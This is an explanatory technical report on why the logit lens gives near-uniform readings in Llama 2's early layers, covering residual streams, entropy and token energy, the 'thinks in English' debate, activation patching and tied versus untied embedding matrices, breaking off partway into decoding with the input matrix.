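# Why Llama 2's early hidden states are misread when projected onto the vocabulary

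## From hidden state to token scores in Llama 2

Llama 2 is a family of large language models that Meta released in July 2023, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Given a stretch of text, each model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. These numbers have no obvious meaning, and the *logit lens* is a simple way to interpret them. It applies the output step that normally follows only the last layer to a hidden state from anywhere in the stack, and shows which words score highest.

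In Llama 2's later layers the lens often gives words that fit the text, but in the first half of the stack it gives probabilities spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. This spread alone doesn't show that the early layers have computed nothing useful, because it depends on both what goes into a hidden state and what the output step does with it.

### One token's way through the model

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes the model as a standard transformer with a few changes, most of them inherited from Llama 1. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. Some words are a single token, others are split into several, and numbers are always split into individual digits. The next steps are easiest to follow in Meta's published model code, which is only a few hundred lines long.

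Llama 2 looks up each token in its input embedding matrix, W_E, which has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry (d is 4,096 in the 7B model). The token's row is its starting vector, $h_0$. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, adds a second vector at this point to mark the token's position. Llama 2 introduces position later, inside the attention blocks, so a given token has the same $h_0$ wherever it appears in the text.

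Each layer then has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It compares the current position with itself and with all earlier positions (never later ones), turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average vectors computed from those positions. In the 7B model 32 "heads" do this side by side in every layer, each with its own learned matrices. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) works on one position at a time. Both blocks return a vector of length d, and the model adds it to what was already there:

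$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors from that layer's attention and MLP blocks. So a hidden state is the starting vector plus two more vectors for every layer so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A block can only add to the stream, so it has to remove a vector by adding that vector's negative.

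The blocks themselves work on a rescaled copy of the stream. An operation called RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, while the stream itself carries on unscaled. After the last layer, L, the model applies RMSNorm once more and multiplies the result by the output matrix, W_U, which many papers call the unembedding:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_L)$$

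W_U has 32,000 rows of length d, one per token, just like W_E, though in Llama 2 the two are separate matrices with separately learned values. The score of token t, its *logit* $z_t$, is the dot product of the normalised state with row t. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

These probabilities are for the *next* token, but the vector at each position starts as the current token's entry in W_E. The layers change this vector only by adding to it, and by the end W_U must be able to map it to a good prediction of the next token.

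*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studies whether Llama 2 passes through English when it handles other languages. It gives the layer counts and widths of the three model sizes, from which the last two columns below are calculated.

| Model | Layers (L) | Width (d) | Vectors added to $h_0$ by the end | Numbers in W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 64 | 131 million |
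| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 80 | 164 million |
| 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 160 | 262 million |

In the 70B model, groups of attention heads also share some of their matrices, which reduces the memory needed to run the model but does not change the equations above.

### The logit lens

The hidden state has the same length at every depth, so W_U can multiply any of them. To see what that amounts to, write the model's real output in terms of the state after some earlier layer $\ell$:

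$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the logit lens as this expression with the whole sum set to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_\ell)$$

(They write it with LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm that many other models use.) At $\ell = L$ no additions are missing, so the lens gives the model's output. At $\ell = 0$ all 64 of the 7B model's additions are missing, and the lens multiplies a normalised row of W_E by W_U. The method needs no training, which is much of its appeal. But the matching length only makes the multiplication possible and doesn't guarantee that the product means anything. The normalisation also rescales a partial sum, whereas in the real model it rescales the full one.

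The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist presented the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applying it to GPT-2. That model's 1.5-billion-parameter version has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and one matrix for both lookup and output. One input was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" only in later ones. Often, a guess of roughly the right sort appeared partway through the layers and was then refined. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense even in GPT-2.

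nostalgebraist also asked why the trick should work at all, and the answer bears directly on Llama 2. One can imagine a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. All the information would survive, and the lens would print rubbish. Two features of real transformers make this less likely. Since every block only adds to the stream, the easiest thing for a layer to learn is to leave the vector roughly as it was. And training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both should keep the layers in something like a common coordinate system.

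Llama 2 has the same additive structure, and Touvron and colleagues also trained it with a weight decay of 0.1. The argument that makes the lens plausible for GPT-2 therefore applies about equally well to Llama 2, yet the lens shows almost nothing useful for half of Llama 2's layers. Either the argument is weaker than it looks or something else in Llama 2 interferes with the lens. nostalgebraist had already noticed a problem with the argument in GPT-2. If changes were always small and gradual, the first layers should have looked like the input token, but they mostly didn't.

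### What a reading can be an answer to

The lens might give a flat distribution for the hidden state after layer 5. Much of the confusion about such readings comes from treating three questions as one: what the model would predict if it stopped at layer 5, what information the state contains, and which of that information the later layers use.

The lens shows exactly what Llama 2 would predict if it stopped after layer 5, because the formula is the model with all later layers removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore class the lens among "early exiting" methods. But nobody trained this truncated model. Training adjusted all 32 layers of the 7B model together so that the state after layer 32 would give good predictions, and it did not directly optimize the state after layer 5 to do the same. A truncated Llama 2 may therefore predict terribly even when the full model predicts well.

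The state *contains* whatever anyone could work out from the vector by any method, so a flat lens reading is little evidence of what it contains. This is clearest for $h_0$, which is a row of W_E. Comparing it with the rows of W_E identifies the input token with certainty (as long as no two rows are identical), whatever the lens outputs. The imaginary rotating model illustrates the same point for every other layer. nostalgebraist was careful about this from the start, and chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way to extract information.

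A flat or wrong reading at one position also gives no information about what the model has stored at another. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text containing the phrase "when people say plasma" twice and applied the lens where the second "plasma" was due. The model predicted the word correctly, but the lens showed it at that position only in the very last layers. The model presumably got the word from the states at its first occurrence, where the lens ranked "plasma" unusually high for an input token.

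If the lens ranks a fitting word first across many prompts, the hidden state must contain enough information to produce that word, because the lens has no other access to the prompt. But if no fitting word appears, the state may still contain that information.

Later layers use the hidden state differently, because none of them reads it through W_U. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) lists the matrices that take their input from Llama 2's residual stream. In each layer, these are the three that attention uses to compute its comparisons and the vectors it averages, and two of the three in the MLP. Each responds strongly to some directions and weakly to others, and these need not be the same directions as for W_U. A later attention head may therefore depend heavily on a part of the hidden state that hardly affects any logit. Hidden states can also contain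 information that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues point out that a probe, a small classifier trained to extract some fact from hidden states, can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance.

Finding out what later layers use requires changing the hidden state, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes. Cancedda did this in Llama 2 and found that the model's predictions depend on parts of the state that the lens tends to miss.

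### Measuring how flat a reading is

The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

H is 0 bits when the model gives one token all the probability, and 1 bit when it splits the probability evenly between two. Each further doubling of the number of equally likely tokens adds another bit. The maximum for Llama 2 is log2(32,000), or 14.97 bits, reached when all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, which means their logits are equal. In a near-uniform reading, W_U gives nearly the same score to almost every token.

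Wendler and colleagues report an entropy of around 14 bits in the early layers, about one bit below the maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An even spread over 16,384 tokens, about half the vocabulary, has an entropy of 14 bits. A distribution that puts 9% on a single token and spreads the rest evenly also has an entropy of about 14 bits, even though that token is far more likely than any of the other 31,999. Entropy alone therefore can't show that the right answer is missing from a reading, so the probability of the right token has to be checked too. Wendler and colleagues found that it was close to zero through the first half of the layers on their translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts.

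Low entropy has the opposite weakness. It shows that the lens output is concentrated, and the token it has concentrated on may be junk.

### Which layer is layer 2?

This report numbers layers from 1. Layer 1 is the first layer with an attention block and an MLP block, $h_0$ is the starting vector before layer 1, and $h_1$ is the state after it. Wendler and colleagues also count from 1, as do Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Cancedda, Meta's code and nostalgebraist count from 0, so nostalgebraist numbers GPT-2's 48 layers from 0 to 47. "Layer 0" can therefore mean either the lookup in W_E or a full transformer layer, depending on the author.

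An offset of one in layer numbering matters because several of the important events in Llama 2 happen abruptly, within a single early layer. Sun and colleagues found that a few coordinates of the hidden state jump to enormous values at layer 2 of the 7B model and layer 4 of the 13B. Cancedda found that the vector that makes the first token of a text draw attention from all the others comes from the MLP block of "L1" in the 7B model and "L3" in the 13B. Adding 1 to Cancedda's numbers gives the same layers that Sun and colleagues identified, but a reader who took the labels at face value would see two events in neighbouring layers and might conclude that the first causes the second.

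## What the logit lens shows in Llama 2, from the first layer to the last

In *decoding intermediate activations in llama 2 7b*, Nina Rimsky (2023) used the logit lens and found that the model's hidden states gave interpretable tokens after most layers, "except a few early ones". For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", tokens relevant to the question first appeared at layer 14 (layer 15 if her count starts from 0, as Meta's code does). This layer also seemed to matter for the model's behaviour. When she mixed in attention activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" there, the model answered that the capital of Germany was Paris. The same change one layer earlier produced only a vague sentence about a popular city.

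Wendler and colleagues, who used Rimsky's code, found almost no probability on the right answer in the first half of the layers. This conflicts with Rimsky's result less than it seems to. Rimsky looked at which tokens ranked highest, and even a nearly flat distribution has a highest-ranked token, which may well be a sensible one. She also decoded the vectors that individual attention and MLP blocks add to the stream. This can make a block's contribution look stronger than it is, because RMSNorm scales a small vector up to the same size as a large one. Wendler and colleagues instead averaged the right answer's probability over many prompts, and their low early readings still need explaining.

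### The prompts

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts whose next token was obvious and belonged to only one language. Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is common in English, French and German). Chinese works well because it has many single-token words and puts no spaces between them. In Llama 2's vocabulary, they found 139 single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, that have a single-token English translation. For each of these words, the lens's output has one entry for the probability of the Chinese answer and one for that of its English equivalent.

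They built three kinds of prompt from the words:

- **Translation.** The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", followed by the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The right next token is 花, "flower". Other prompts start from German or Russian.
- **Repetition.** The layout is the same, but both sides are Chinese, so the model only has to copy the last word.
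- **Cloze.** The model has to fill in a missing word, for example in a sentence about something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens. Two solved examples come first. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers had them translated.

This gave 353 prompts for translation into Chinese and 139 for each of the other two tasks. The researchers repeated all three tasks with answers in German, French and Russian, where only some of the words are single tokens (43% in German, 55% in French and 13% in Russian). For these languages, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word, and excluded words that begin with the same token as their English equivalent.

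They ran all three sizes of Llama 2 with the weights rounded to 8 bits, which saves memory, and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. In the translation and repetition prompts, this token is always the opening quotation mark, so its starting vector $h_0$ is the same in every prompt. Any information about flowers that the lens shows there must have come from earlier positions through attention.

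### Three phases

On the translation and cloze prompts, all three model sizes behave similarly. In the first half of the layers, both the Chinese answer and its English equivalent get almost no probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply. It then declines while the Chinese word's probability slowly increases, overtakes it and rises sharply over the last five layers. With "fleur" in the 7B model, the lens shows "flower" in the intermediate layers and 花 at the end.

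Wendler and colleagues analysed the 70B model most closely, on translation into Chinese, and divided its 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | Language with the higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The English phase involves more than the one translated word. The researchers also mapped hidden states and tokens together, placing a state close to a token if the lens gives that token a high probability. Each prompt's path ran through a cluster of English tokens before reaching a cluster of Chinese ones.

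The one clear exception is when the model only has to copy a Chinese word, where Chinese rises together with English or even faster. Copying in German, French and Russian still shows English first, though less strongly than translation does. Estonian, which is rare in the training data, also overtakes English in the intermediate layers when the 7B model copies it, but comes after English in translation. The researchers found Llama 2's pattern in Mistral-7B too, a model from a different company.

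### Token energy

Entropy describes the token probabilities, but doesn't say how much of the hidden state goes into producing them. For this Wendler and colleagues defined token energy, which compares the direction of a state with the directions of the rows of W_U. If $u_t$ is the row for token t, v is the vocabulary size and h is the normalised state, their formula amounts to

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

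The numerator is the mean squared cosine between the state and the rows, and the denominator is the same quantity for pairs of rows. A state has a token energy of 100% when it aligns with the rows as well as the rows align with each other on average.

The percentages in the table are values of E, not E². A token energy of 20% means that the state's mean squared cosine with the rows is only 4% of the mean for pairs of rows, and 30% means 9%. This ratio therefore more than doubles over the last ten layers, but it remains small even at the end, when the model is about to output a Chinese word.

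Oddly, token energy hardly moves around layer 40, where the entropy falls from 14 bits to one or two. The size of the numbers involved explains how the lens's prediction can suddenly become so concentrated when the state doesn't turn towards the rows of W_U in general. It also gives a baseline for the early layers.

### The reading of a random vector

We can roughly estimate how flat the lens's reading would be for a vector pointing in a random direction, unrelated to any token, from the figures Wendler and colleagues give for the 70B model. They don't make this calculation themselves, but they report that the rows of W_U have a mean length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

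After normalisation a hidden state has length $\sqrt{d}$, about 90.5 in the 70B model. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed row averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The logit is the product of the two lengths and the cosine, so for a row of length 1.52 its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{d} \times 1.52 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = 1.52$$

The width of the model cancels out. With 32,000 logits scattered in a bell curve of this width, the average of $e^z$ is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, and the average logit, weighted by probability, is $\sigma^2$. Putting these into the definition of entropy gives

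$$H \approx \log_2 v - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\ln 2} = 14.97 - 1.67 = 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

Llama 2's early readings, at around 14 bits, are about as flat as a random direction's, and perhaps slightly flatter. The difference of 0.7 bits is too small to support a conclusion. The estimate ignores the learned gain in the final RMSNorm, which could move the result either way. It also treats all rows as equally long, and allowing for the reported spread in their lengths would lower the result by roughly 0.3 bits. Finally, it wrongly assumes that the rows are unrelated to each other.

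Almost any direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions gives a flat reading, so the early states would give one too if they had no particular relation to W_U. The early layers don't need to actively flatten the output. This doesn't mean the states are random, since their information may lie in directions that have little to do with next-token scores.

The sudden confidence after layer 40 follows from the same numbers. If all the other logits look random, a single token needs a logit of about 11.5 to get half the probability. Dividing that logit by the two lengths, 90.5 and 1.52, gives a cosine of 0.084, or an angle of about 85 degrees. The hidden state can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the row for "flower" while "flower" still gets half the probability. One such cosine among 32,000 barely changes the mean, so token energy stays about the same.

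Token energy and entropy aren't interchangeable, because entropy depends mostly on the few rows of W_U with the highest scores, while token energy averages over all of them. A low token energy means that most of the state makes little difference to the logits. W_U has full rank, so every direction has some effect on the logits, even if it is small.

### Do the early layers contain nothing?

The logit lens gives near-uniform readings for the first forty layers, but if the full model can translate "fleur", the hidden states after layer 40, taken over all positions, must already contain everything from the prompt that it needs to do so. Layers 41 to 80 receive no other input. The same argument applies to layer 5 or any other layer.

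But the lens readings come from a single position, the quotation mark, and the claim might be closer to the truth there. The state at that position could lack any information about flowers until halfway through the model, while other positions hold it.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B with activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts, copied a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checked how the output changed. In one example, the first prompt was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the second was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied only the last token's state, one layer at a time, across 200 pairs of prompts.

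Up to layer 12, the copied state made no real difference, and the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. (Dumas and colleagues count layers from 0, so the numbers here are one higher than theirs.) From about layer 13 to layer 16, the model tended to answer "limone", the Italian word for lemon. After that it answered "libro", the Italian word for book. So the output language reaches the last position around layer 13, and the concept around layer 17. In further tests with other prompt layouts, Dumas and colleagues found that before layer 12 the state held information about the prompt's layout but not about the translation task.

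This partly vindicates the lens. The English word's probability starts to rise around the middle of the 7B model's 32 layers, about when the concept arrives. The lens gives no probability to "flower" at the quotation mark's position in layer 8 largely because the model hasn't yet moved the concept of a flower to that position. No correction to the lens could find the concept there before it arrives.

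The concept is already available at another token position, though. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the last token of the word to be translated, from some layer onwards. If they started at layer 16 or earlier, the model translated the replacement word into the language of the second prompt with high probability. The final position evidently gets the concept from the word's position at around layer 16. The experiment doesn't show how early the concept forms, because the researchers also replaced the states after all later layers.

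We also can't learn much about the purpose of the early layers from the readings at the quotation mark. Wendler and colleagues suggest that in the first phase the model builds a better representation of the current token, for example by joining the pieces of a split word. That is plausible for tokens inside words, but in most of their prompts the current token is a quotation mark, which hardly tests the idea.

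Timing explains why the right answer is absent from the early readings, but not why they are so flat. At layer 8, the state at the quotation mark still has some information about the token and the prompt's layout. Even a crude guess at what follows a quotation mark, based only on how common different tokens are, would be far from uniform, yet the lens shows a flatter distribution than that.

### Does Llama 2 think in English?

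The middle phase has attracted far more attention than the flat one. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers work with concepts, which aren't words in any language. English made up 89.7% of the training data, so the vector for the concept of a flower ends up closer to the row for "flower" than to the row for 花. The lens can output only tokens, and it gives the nearest ones. On this view, English is a pivot in a semantic sense, but the model doesn't first write an English answer and then translate it. *LinguaMap* (2026) makes a stronger claim when it cites Wendler's paper as confirmation that models like Llama 2 implicitly reason in English-based latent spaces.

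Their main evidence for this is the low token energy in the middle layers, which leaves a lot of room for information that isn't about the next token. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The states in the last ten layers definitely encode a particular Chinese word, yet their token energy only reaches 30%. A state that encoded the English word "flower", plus a lot of context, might also have a token energy of 20%.

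The patching experiments provide better evidence. Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states for the same concept from prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian), averaged them, and inserted the average into a prompt for translation from French to Chinese. Llama 2 7B translated the concept better from this average than from a state taken from a single prompt. If each language had its own entangled version of the concept, the average should have been incoherent. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not improve translation in this way. They saw the same gain from averaging across languages in Llama 2 70B and several other models.

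This is good evidence that the languages share a representation instead of each having its own, but it doesn't show that the shared representation is neutral rather than close to English. If Llama 2 turned every input into something like English, averaging five such states would also give a cleaner version of the same representation.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the view that they do, using four models other than Llama 2. They applied the logit lens while the models wrote whole sentences, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" or "of".

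Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding a vector to the hidden states that pushed the text towards a topic. Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that in a neutral space, vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well. This evidence is more valuable because it doesn't depend on the lens. But English vectors might also work better because the models know English best and represent a topic more cleanly in it.

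More recent work makes it seem less likely that models finish an answer in English and then translate it. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took the last-token state from translations that Gemma-3-4b did well and patched it into translations that it did badly. Near the middle of the model's 34 layers, states from prompts that asked for English switched the output to English, whether they came from the same text or an unrelated one. At this point, then, the state carried a language but not yet the content. The content came one layer later, and the choice of a specific non-English language about seven layers after that. They found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but didn't test Llama 2.

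The intermediate tokens can also be from a language other than English. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 13B rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in the script used for Hindi. In the upper half of the layers, the lens showed pieces of "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters, before the target script appeared. This is one example, chosen partly because it is easy to read, but the researchers counted similar cases in several newer models. These readings and Wendler's are both in Latin script.

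The language in the middle layers also depends on training data, so it isn't fixed by the architecture. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), summarising earlier work, says that Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Japanese, defaults to its dominant training language instead of English. Gurgurov and colleagues summarise the same line of work a little differently, saying that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language.

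*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the use of the lens to infer a hidden state's language. It studies *fitted* lenses, which learn from sample text how to transform a hidden state before W_U turns it into scores. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English text gave "London" and one fitted on Chinese text gave 伦敦, from the same hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B. In Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of the 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed on at most 10%.

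He and colleagues conclude that the language of the tokens can't by itself establish the language of the computation. The plain logit lens has no sample text to choose, so their result doesn't carry over to Llama 2 directly. But W_U is itself a product of training, and in Llama 2 nearly 90% of that training was on English. A preference for "flower" over 花 could therefore come from the hidden state, from W_U, or from both. (For the same reason Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens, whose training towards the model's final output would have hidden the English phase.)

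The evidence somewhat favors the concept-space interpretation of Llama 2 over literal translation through English, mostly because of the patching results. The logit lens alone can't decide between them. It shows that "flower" scores higher than 花 when a middle-layer state is projected onto the vocabulary with W_U, but this result depends on both the state and W_U.

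## Separate input and output embedding matrices

Many language models use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 ties its matrices, but Llama 2 doesn't. A copy of the 7B model's configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face sets "tie_word_embeddings" to false. Tying would remove only about 2% of the 7B model's parameters, but it removes a much larger share in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that tying would cut Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, from 70 million parameters to 45 million.

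Separate input and output embedding matrices are a common and partly correct explanation for the logit lens's failure in early layers. On this account, an early hidden state is still mostly made of W_E's vectors, so W_U can't decode it. But the lens is also unreliable in models that use the same matrix for both.

### The reading before layer 1

Let $e_s$ be the row of W_E for the input token s, and $u_t$ the row of W_U for some token t. Leaving aside its learned gain, RMSNorm rescales $e_s$ to length $\sqrt{d}$. At layer 0 the lens therefore gives token t the score

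$$z_t = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert u_t\rVert \cos(u_t, e_s)$$

In a tied model $u_t = e_t$, so the input token is scored against its own vector. That cosine is 1, and the scores become

$$z_s = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert e_s\rVert, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert e_t\rVert \cos(e_t, e_s)$$

The input token gets the highest logit unless another token's row is long enough to make up for its smaller cosine. If Llama 2 70B had used W_U as both its input and output embedding matrix, a typical input token would get a logit of about 90.5 × 1.52 = 138, using the lengths from the random-vector estimate. A closely related token, with a cosine of 0.5, would get 69. After softmax, the input token would have almost all the probability.

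This echo can fail if all the rows share a large common component. The rows then point in nearly the same direction, so the token with the longest row gets the highest score whatever the input was. The smallest version of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, seems to have a shared component of this kind.

In an untied model, nothing makes $\cos(u_s, e_s)$ large. Training still affects the products of the two matrices, because $h_0$ is part of the sum to which $W_U$ is applied at the end, but it rewards a high score for the *next* token. If this direct route has any effect, it should align $e_s$ with the output rows of tokens that often follow $s$. Few tokens are often followed by themselves, so there is no reason for $e_s$ to align with $u_s$. If $e_s$ has no particular relation to any row of $W_U$, the reading is nearly as flat as the one calculated earlier for a random vector.

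### A model with two tokens

Consider a language with only two tokens, "tick" and "tock", which always alternate. Let d be 4. The input vectors are (2, 0, 0, 0) for "tick" and (0, 2, 0, 0) for "tock". Both have a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm leaves them unchanged.

With a shared matrix, the input "tick" gets a logit of 2 × 2 = 4 for "tick" and 0 for "tock". Softmax turns these logits into a 98% probability for "tick", which is the wrong answer. The layers have to add (−2, 2, 0, 0), which removes "tick" and writes "tock".

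Now give the model a separate W_U, with (0, 0, 2, 0) for "tick" and (0, 0, 0, 2) for "tock". Both logits start at 0, so the lens gives 50% to each. The layers can produce the right answer by adding (0, 0, 0, 2), without removing anything. Suppose that in both models half of the change comes from one layer and half from the next:

| State after input "tick" | Shared matrix | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
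| Before the layers | 98% "tick" | 50% each |
| After half the change | 50% each | 86% "tock" |
| After the whole change | 98% "tock" | 94% "tock" |

Both models have to get from "tick" to "tock", and both produce one completely flat reading along the way. Whether the input and output embedding matrices are tied determines only where the readings start.

The final state of the untied model is (2, 0, 0, 2). Multiplying it by W_U gives 94% for "tock", but multiplying it by W_E gives 94% for "tick". The state still contains the input token, in coordinates that W_U ignores. The leftover "tick" makes the vector longer, so RMSNorm shrinks it more, but this only slightly lowers the confidence in "tock".

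The example is artificial because it gives each token two coordinates of its own. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions, so it can't give each token even one. Its input and output vectors overlap in a messier way, and how much they overlap has to be measured.

### How different the two matrices are in practice

Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's input row and its output row in two untied models. The average was 0.012 in OLMo-1B (July 2024) and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so a token's two vectors are about as unrelated as two random directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also describes the two vectors as "largely orthogonal" in several untied models.

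The matrices still have a lot in common. When Lopardo and colleagues aligned them with the best single rotation, the average cosine rose to 0.44 in OLMo and 0.46 in Pythia. An unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.57 and 0.52 (the paper's text gives 0.44 for Pythia, but its table has 0.52). The two matrices also share many of each token's ten nearest neighbours (46% in OLMo, 61% in Pythia and 37% in Qwen3-8B). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which studies Pythia, describes the two matrices as coupled but not identical.

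This is a milder version of nostalgebraist's hypothetical rotating model. A rotation accounts for only part of the difference between W_E and W_U.

The matrices also develop differently during training. Both start as random numbers, so a token's input and output vectors are almost perpendicular at first. After 20,000 training steps in the untied OLMo-1B, the output rows had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input rows. By the end of training in Pythia-1B, the similarity was 0.21 for the output rows and 0.32 for the input rows. The output matrix W_U changes earlier and faster than the input matrix W_E because the prediction error reaches it directly. Apparently nothing in training aligns the two.

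None of these measurements were made on Llama 2. The most similar models with published results are three Llama 3 models, which are also untied. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) computes the similarity between every pair of the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then compares the patterns of similarity across models. The patterns are largely the same for the output matrices but not for the input matrices. Predicting text seems to constrain the arrangement of W_U more than that of W_E. This makes a close match between the two matrices in Llama 2 less likely, though the evidence is indirect.

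### Does tying fix the lens?

If the lens failed in early layers mainly because the input and output embedding matrices are separate, it should work in the early layers of models that tie them. According to Hugging Face's documentation, GPT-Neo and BLOOM tie them by default. Meta's OPT-125M very probably does too, since small models of that time usually did.

Belrose and colleagues tried the lens on all three. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32, even later than in Llama 2. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the input token had very high probability at many layers and positions.

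| Model | Matrices | What the lens shows in early layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | shared | sometimes nonsense, then rough guesses |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | shared | nothing interpretable |
| BLOOM, OPT-125M | shared (OPT probably) | often the input token |
| Llama 2 | separate | nearly uniform probabilities |

So tying the input and output embedding matrices is not enough to make the lens work. The layer-0 formula predicts the input echo, but it only covers the state before layer 1. After that, how long the echo lasts depends on what the layers do. In GPT-2 the first layers mostly didn't decode to the input token, so the echo must fade quickly, while in BLOOM it lasts through much of the network.

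An echo of the input token is arguably more misleading than a flat reading. If the input token is "flower" and the projection also gives "flower", a reader could easily take it for a prediction or a sign that the model's processing is focused on flowers. It may only mean that the layers haven't yet removed the token's input embedding.

The models in the table differ in far more than tying, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Lopardo and colleagues came closer by comparing the untied OLMo-1B with a tied version that has the same core architecture but was trained on a different edition of the data. They used the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, and measured the KL divergence between its output and the model's final output. This divergence is 0 bits when the two distributions match. At the input layer, it was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the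 untied one. The gap was bigger between the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B (17 bits against 7) and between the tied Qwen3-4B and the untied Qwen3-8B (25 against 12).

On this measure, tied models are harder to read in their early layers. Lopardo and colleagues think the shared matrix is shaped mainly by its use at the output and is poorly suited to the first layers. After alignment, the tied OLMo matrix has an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix, but only 0.53 with its input matrix.

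The two larger gaps look suspicious, though. If the divergence is measured in the usual direction, a lens that gave every token the same probability would be at most $\log_2 50{,}257 = 15.6$ bits from GPT-Neo's final output. A learned correction that ends up at 17 bits is worse than that, which suggests that its training stopped too early. The echo might be the cause. Belrose and colleagues start each correction as the plain logit lens. If Lopardo and colleagues did the same, the corrections for the tied models began by assigning the wrong token a high probability, which is a much worse starting point than a flat distribution. The OLMo gap could partly have the same cause, so it isn't clear that the tied model's early states are less informative.

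### Reading Llama 2 with the input matrix

If Llama 2's early states are still organised like W_E, then it should be possible to decode them with W_E. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues used W_E this way in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) while studying how the 7B model joins pieces of words.

They took words that are normally a single token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The hidden state at the second piece starts as the vector for "ts", so if W_E later ranks "cats" first there, the layers must have put the word together. Checking whether W_E recovers the input token would show little about what the layers had done, because the token's starting vector is part of the running sum.

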